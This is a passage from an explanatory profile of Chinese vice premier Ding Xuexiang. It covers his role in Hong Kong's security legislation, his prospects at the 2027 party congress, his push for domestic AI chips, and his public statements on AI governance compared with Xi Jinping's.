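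His best-known intervention concerned Article 23 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document. The article requires the territory to pass its own laws against offences such as treason, sedition and the theft of state secrets. The Hong Kong government had tried to pass such a law in 2003 but withdrew its bill after huge protests. In early March 2024 Ding met Hong Kong's deputies to the National People's Congress and called on the territory to finish the legislation quickly. The government sent its bill to the legislature on 8 March, and lawmakers passed it unanimously on 19 March.

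The process was already well advanced before Ding's call, although the speed makes it look as though he gave the order. Beijing had told Hong Kong in 2020 to complete the law as soon as possible, and John Lee, the territory's chief executive, held a four-week public consultation from 30 January 2024. Ding's call made it plain that Beijing would not welcome a delay, and it may have shortened the debate in a legislature that had no real opposition left.

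His other appearances have been more routine. In November 2023 he met about 150 young people from the two territories and promised help with study, jobs and housing. He speaks to Hong Kong's deputies during the annual session in Beijing, and in March 2026 he urged the city's legislature to play its part in an "executive-led system", in which the chief executive takes the lead.

### The 2027 congress

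The next party congress will decide whether Ding stays on the Standing Committee. He turns 65 in September 2027, according to his official birth date. By a custom about 20 years old, Politburo members retire if they are 68 or older when a congress meets. If the congress is in the autumn, as recent ones have been, Ding will be the only current Standing Committee member under 68, because Li Qiang reaches that age in July 2027.

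Xi has weakened the custom in both directions. In 2022 he stayed on at 69 and kept General Zhang Youxia, who was 72. He also dropped Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, another Standing Committee member, who were both 67. Ding's age therefore removes one obstacle but does not guarantee him a place.

The Central Committee's meeting of 26–29 October 2026 set the timing of the next party congress but did not settle the leadership line-up. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that the committee adopted a resolution on party discipline. Loo (2026) reported in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, for Singapore's *Straits Times*, that the congress will meet in the second half of 2027 and that observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term. The meeting also confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party,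 including Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member. Chen Gang, who co-wrote the 2023 study of the new cabinet, told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members, which he called unprecedented since China's economic reforms began in the late 1970s.

If Li Qiang retires, Ding would be an obvious candidate for premier in March 2028. Zhu Rongji and Li Keqiang rose from executive vice premier to premier, though Zhang Gaoli and Han Zheng did not. MERICS judged in 2022 that Ding was young enough for two terms on the Standing Committee, which would take him to 2032.

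His chances of succeeding Xi look weaker. In 2022 Cai reported one expert's view that Ding's age would make him a contender in ten years, but he will be 70 by then, past the customary limit. Deng Yuwen, a Chinese political commentator in the United States, argued in *Foreign Policy* in November 2026 that no recognised successor was likely to emerge before the congress. He thinks naming one heir now would create a rival centre of power, so he expects Xi to test a pool of officials in important provincial posts. They would be people born between about 1967 and 1975, which makes Ding at least four years too old.

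Being seen as a possible heir is also dangerous. On 24 November 2026, state media announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, whom some observers had tipped to succeed Xi. In *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, Yang (2026) sees the case as an example of a standing problem for dictators, who need to arrange a succession but cannot tolerate an identifiable successor. Ding may be safer because he is a less plausible heir. Deng considers the possibility that Xi will govern until about 2037, when Ding will be about 75.

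## What has he done and said about science, chips and artificial intelligence?

Ding oversees the science ministry as vice premier and heads the party commission that directs it. Since 2025, the best-documented part of this work has been China's effort to make its own chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The party created the commission in March 2023 to put science policy under its direct control. Until then, several leading groups had shared the work, including one under the State Council that the premier headed. The change came five months after the United States sharply restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The leadership wanted one body that could set priorities across ministries, universities, companies and the armed forces.

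The commission chooses the main national research goals and projects and coordinates the state's laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office, preparing its business and carrying out its decisions. In the same reform, the ministry handed much of its day-to-day work to other departments. The agriculture ministry took over policy on farm technology, for example, and the industry ministry took over high-tech industrial parks.

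For 15 months the party did not say who led the new body. South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* reported that Xinhua first identified Ding as the head in June 2024, in its account of a speech to leading scientists in Beijing. He may have held the post from the start.

Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that Liu He, the lowest-ranked of the previous four vice premiers, used to handle science policy, and that giving it to a member of the Standing Committee showed stronger political will. Neil Thomas called the appointment an example of "delegated centralisation", in which Xi keeps the final say but passes more policy work to trusted aides, who can also take the blame for mistakes. A political scientist at Nanjing University guessed that Ding's age had helped, because he could stay in office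 long enough to see slow research projects through.

The commission publishes very little about its meetings, so the main evidence of what Ding does as its head comes from speeches, tours and press reports.

### The campaign for Chinese AI chips

Companies train AI models on thousands of specialised processors working together, and the American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones. China wanted to replace such imports long before Ding took his present job. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2025) that the government had been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade. He said that private companies might prefer American chips but that the state had kept to its long-term aim.

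Ding took over this policy after American controls had made it urgent. American Affairs, a US policy journal, lists him and the semiconductor team at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, among those leading the country's response. The commission also has a newer AI group, since policies on chips and AI increasingly overlap.

The most detailed claim about Ding's personal role comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in July 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had given him a closed-door briefing in the summer of 2025. According to the opening of the article, republished by the Irish business site The Currency, Huawei showed Ding its newest AI processors and explained how it meant to compete with Nvidia. It forecast that within three years China could manage without foreign suppliers in certain key parts of the field. Huawei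 had a commercial interest in making this forecast because it hoped to sell more chips.

The Journal also reported that Ding had warned large AI users who resisted domestic chips. Neither Beijing nor Huawei appears to have publicly confirmed either story. In late July, Jay Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) gave the general picture some support, citing market sources who said Beijing was directly pressing Chinese AI giants to use more local chips. But those sources may have known of the Journal's article, and the pressure they described may not have come from Ding himself.

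In November 2025 Reuters reported a directive that all new state-funded data centres must use chips from Chinese suppliers, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Beijing has also urged technology companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American rules. A survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, reported by Fortune (2026), found that Nvidia's products remained popular but that its market share would probably shrink. It is unclear how many of these measures began with Ding.

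His public statements became more pointed in 2026. On 29 April he gave the main speech at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. He said Chinese AI had to develop through independent innovation to "withstand any containment or suppression", as translated in *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), a brief by the policy consultancy Trivium China. He also called for "full-chain breakthroughs", meaning that China should master every stage of the technology.

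The phrase "at all costs" is Trivium's. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) gives international cooperation as much weight as self-reliance in its account of Ding's speech. China can pursue both aims by sharing models and research abroad while it stops depending on American hardware.

Nine days later, state television's main evening news showed Ding at a Huawei laboratory in Shanghai that does basic research on chips. The company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, received him. Iris Deng reported in *Huawei's secretive chip lab featured on prime-time TV* that the laboratory had never appeared on national television before, and linked the broadcast to President Trump's state visit to China, due to begin on 13 May. In this reading, Beijing wanted to show that American controls were failing.

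The timing suggests a message to Washington, but the trip was also part of a tour of research sites in Fujian, Shanghai and Beijing, according to Washinmura's *Ding Xuexiang Investigates Huawei Chip Basic Technology Laboratory* (2026). Ding also visited the battery maker CATL, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a national laboratory at Huairou, outside Beijing. He urged researchers to persevere, using a Chinese saying about spending ten years sharpening a sword that he had also used in his speech of June 2024.

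On 9 July 2026 Ding spoke to members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's two highest scientific bodies. He asked them for original discoveries, breakthroughs in core technologies and closer links between research and industry's needs. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), he wanted AI to change how scientists do research and to speed up discovery. Xinhua's summary includes nothing on the dangers of AI.

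### Does the policy starve AI companies of computing power?

The main objection to the campaign is that Chinese AI companies need more chips than Chinese factories can make. Trivium argued this in April 2026, after the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Nvidia had restarted production in March after Chinese customers placed orders, and Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had signalled that it would buy. But Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

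Trivium blamed Beijing for keeping the chips out and called this a huge mistake. It said that Chinese models had stayed fairly close to the best American ones, but that Chinese AI laboratories earned roughly a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue, partly because they had too few chips to serve their customers. A chip industry also needs buyers, and if AI companies cannot grow, they will have less money to spend on Huawei's products.

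The shortage is partly due to Huawei's individual chips being weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by linking large numbers of them into clusters, so a customer needs more chips for the same work. MERICS estimated that the planned output of Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would meet only a fraction of domestic demand. Huawei's rivals cannot easily fill the gap because all the Chinese designers depend on SMIC's factories.

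Ding does not seem to have answered the objection directly. In his Fuzhou speech, he made the basic case for the policy, that a country that relies on foreign chips can lose them at any time. On the H200, the *Global Times*, a party-run newspaper, blamed Nvidia, saying the company wanted full payment in advance with no refunds, which was unfair when American policy could change without warning. That would explain why some customers hesitated, but it doesn't address Trivium's claim that Beijing would not let the chips in.

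Ding's argument gained force in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia. Such use had been an important way round the earlier controls. *恐應驗黃仁勳「限制反使中國更強」 路透獨家：騰訊、阿里、字節2027轉投國產晶片* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of a Reuters report, describes the effect. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but was now considering spending up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips with Chinese suppliers instead. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were making similar changes, though none of the three had settled on an amount.

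The same account also supports the critics. People in the industry expected the switch to slow the development of AI models, and American rules made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories and for SMIC to expand. Tencent's total spending in 2027 might fall below its 2026 level. The new controls show why China wants its own supply, but not that it was wise to turn down legal imports in the spring, because any H200s bought then and installed in China would still be working.

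State media have suggested that better coordination can ease the shortage. In the *Global Times* article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, Chen Qingrui (2026) cites a model that the Chinese company SenseTime released on 17 November. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to run it on the first day. Such work makes domestic chips easier to use but does not increase their supply.

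China has made progress on the chips themselves. In September 2026 Huawei introduced a faster computing cluster only months after launching the previous one, and said that new chips would follow in 2028 and 2029. AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) added that, according to analysts, China still often relied on American chips for training, the most demanding stage of building a model. In December the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that ByteDance had done the main training of one model family, Seed-OSS, on domestic chips. The three-year forecast that the Journal attributed to Huawei runs until about the summer of 2028, so it is too early to judge.

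### What he has said about AI risk

Ding spoke about the dangers of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2025. According to press accounts, he said it could be Ali Baba's treasure cave or Pandora's box. He compared developing it to driving, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He warned that reckless competition between countries would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He asked governments to work out strong rules together, with the United Nations at the centre.

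He spoke about AI again on 3 September 2026 at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok, Russia. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that he set out four Chinese positions, on development, safety, wide access and joint governance. On safety, he said it was essential to prevent misuse and always keep AI under human control. He again said the United Nations should have a key role.

Ding made both sets of remarks to international audiences. He has stressed self-reliance far more when speaking to Chinese officials, scientists and companies. His calls for domestic chips have been accompanied by directives, pressure on buyers and changes in company budgets, but his appeals for AI safety set no limit on what a developer may build and no deadline for a treaty.

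China does have rules on AI safety. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Trivium China described it as an effort to both speed up development and strengthen security. The planning agency is in Ding's portfolio, so he may have had a part in the guidance, but there is no public sign that he did.

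### His own views or the party's?

The table compares Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with Ding's remarks in Vladivostok, a good comparison because Ding spoke less than seven weeks later. Xi's words come from *Full text*, Xinhua's English version (Xi, 2026), and Ding's come from Sputnik's report.

| Subject | Xi, 17 July 2026 | Ding, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
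| Growth | AI is a new engine of the world economy and speeds up the shift to new sources of growth | The same two points |
| Safety | Prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control | The same |
| Means of control | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None listed |
| Access | Close the digital divide and avoid a new historical injustice | The same |
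| Culture | Protect the diversity of civilisations | Not mentioned |
| National security | Oppose putting one country's security above that of others | Not mentioned |
| Governance | Multilateral, with an important role for the United Nations | Multilateral, with a key role for the United Nations |

Ding's wording is just as close to Xi's in Chinese. A Xinhua commentary (2026) quotes Xi's original wording on safety, and Ding used the same phrases for building a firm line of defence and for preventing misuse. He used a slightly different word for human "control", but the meaning is essentially the same. At one point he said "I think", but only to add that everyone should agree about sharing AI's benefits. Ding shortened and rearranged Xi's speech without adding a position of his own.

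Ding's remarks at Davos, including his comparison with a car's brakes, are harder to trace, since he made them 18 months before Xi's address in Shanghai, which likened AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. But Ding, or whoever drafted his remarks, was putting existing official policy into livelier language. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable in October 2023.

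Xi's Shanghai speech is a poorer guide to Ding's statements on chips, because Xi was addressing foreign guests and spoke mostly of openness and sharing. In Fuzhou, Ding took the line that Xi had already taken in April 2025, when Xi told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and build its own hardware and software. Ding's other stock phrases, such as a "new system" for mobilising the whole country's resources, are also standard party language. If Ding has had an influence of his own, it is more likely to be in how hard he has pushed companies to comply, and the Journal's report is the main evidence for that.

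### Does his engineering past show?

Neil Thomas told the South China Morning Post that Ding's engineering degree and his years at the Shanghai institute made him a good fit for the commission. That background may have helped him get the job, but it was hardly a requirement, since Liu He, who handled science policy before him, is an economist.

In the published accounts of his speeches, Ding sets goals and calls for effort without discussing how a chip works or which technical problem China should solve first. His call for research to meet industry's needs is weak evidence that he is drawing on personal experience. It recalls the 1990s, when Chinese institutes like the one he directed had to earn more of their own income, but the same call appears in party documents. His background would have been relevant at the Huawei laboratory, because chipmaking depends heavily on materials. State television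 broadcast pictures of his conversation with Ren Zhengfei but did not disclose what they discussed.
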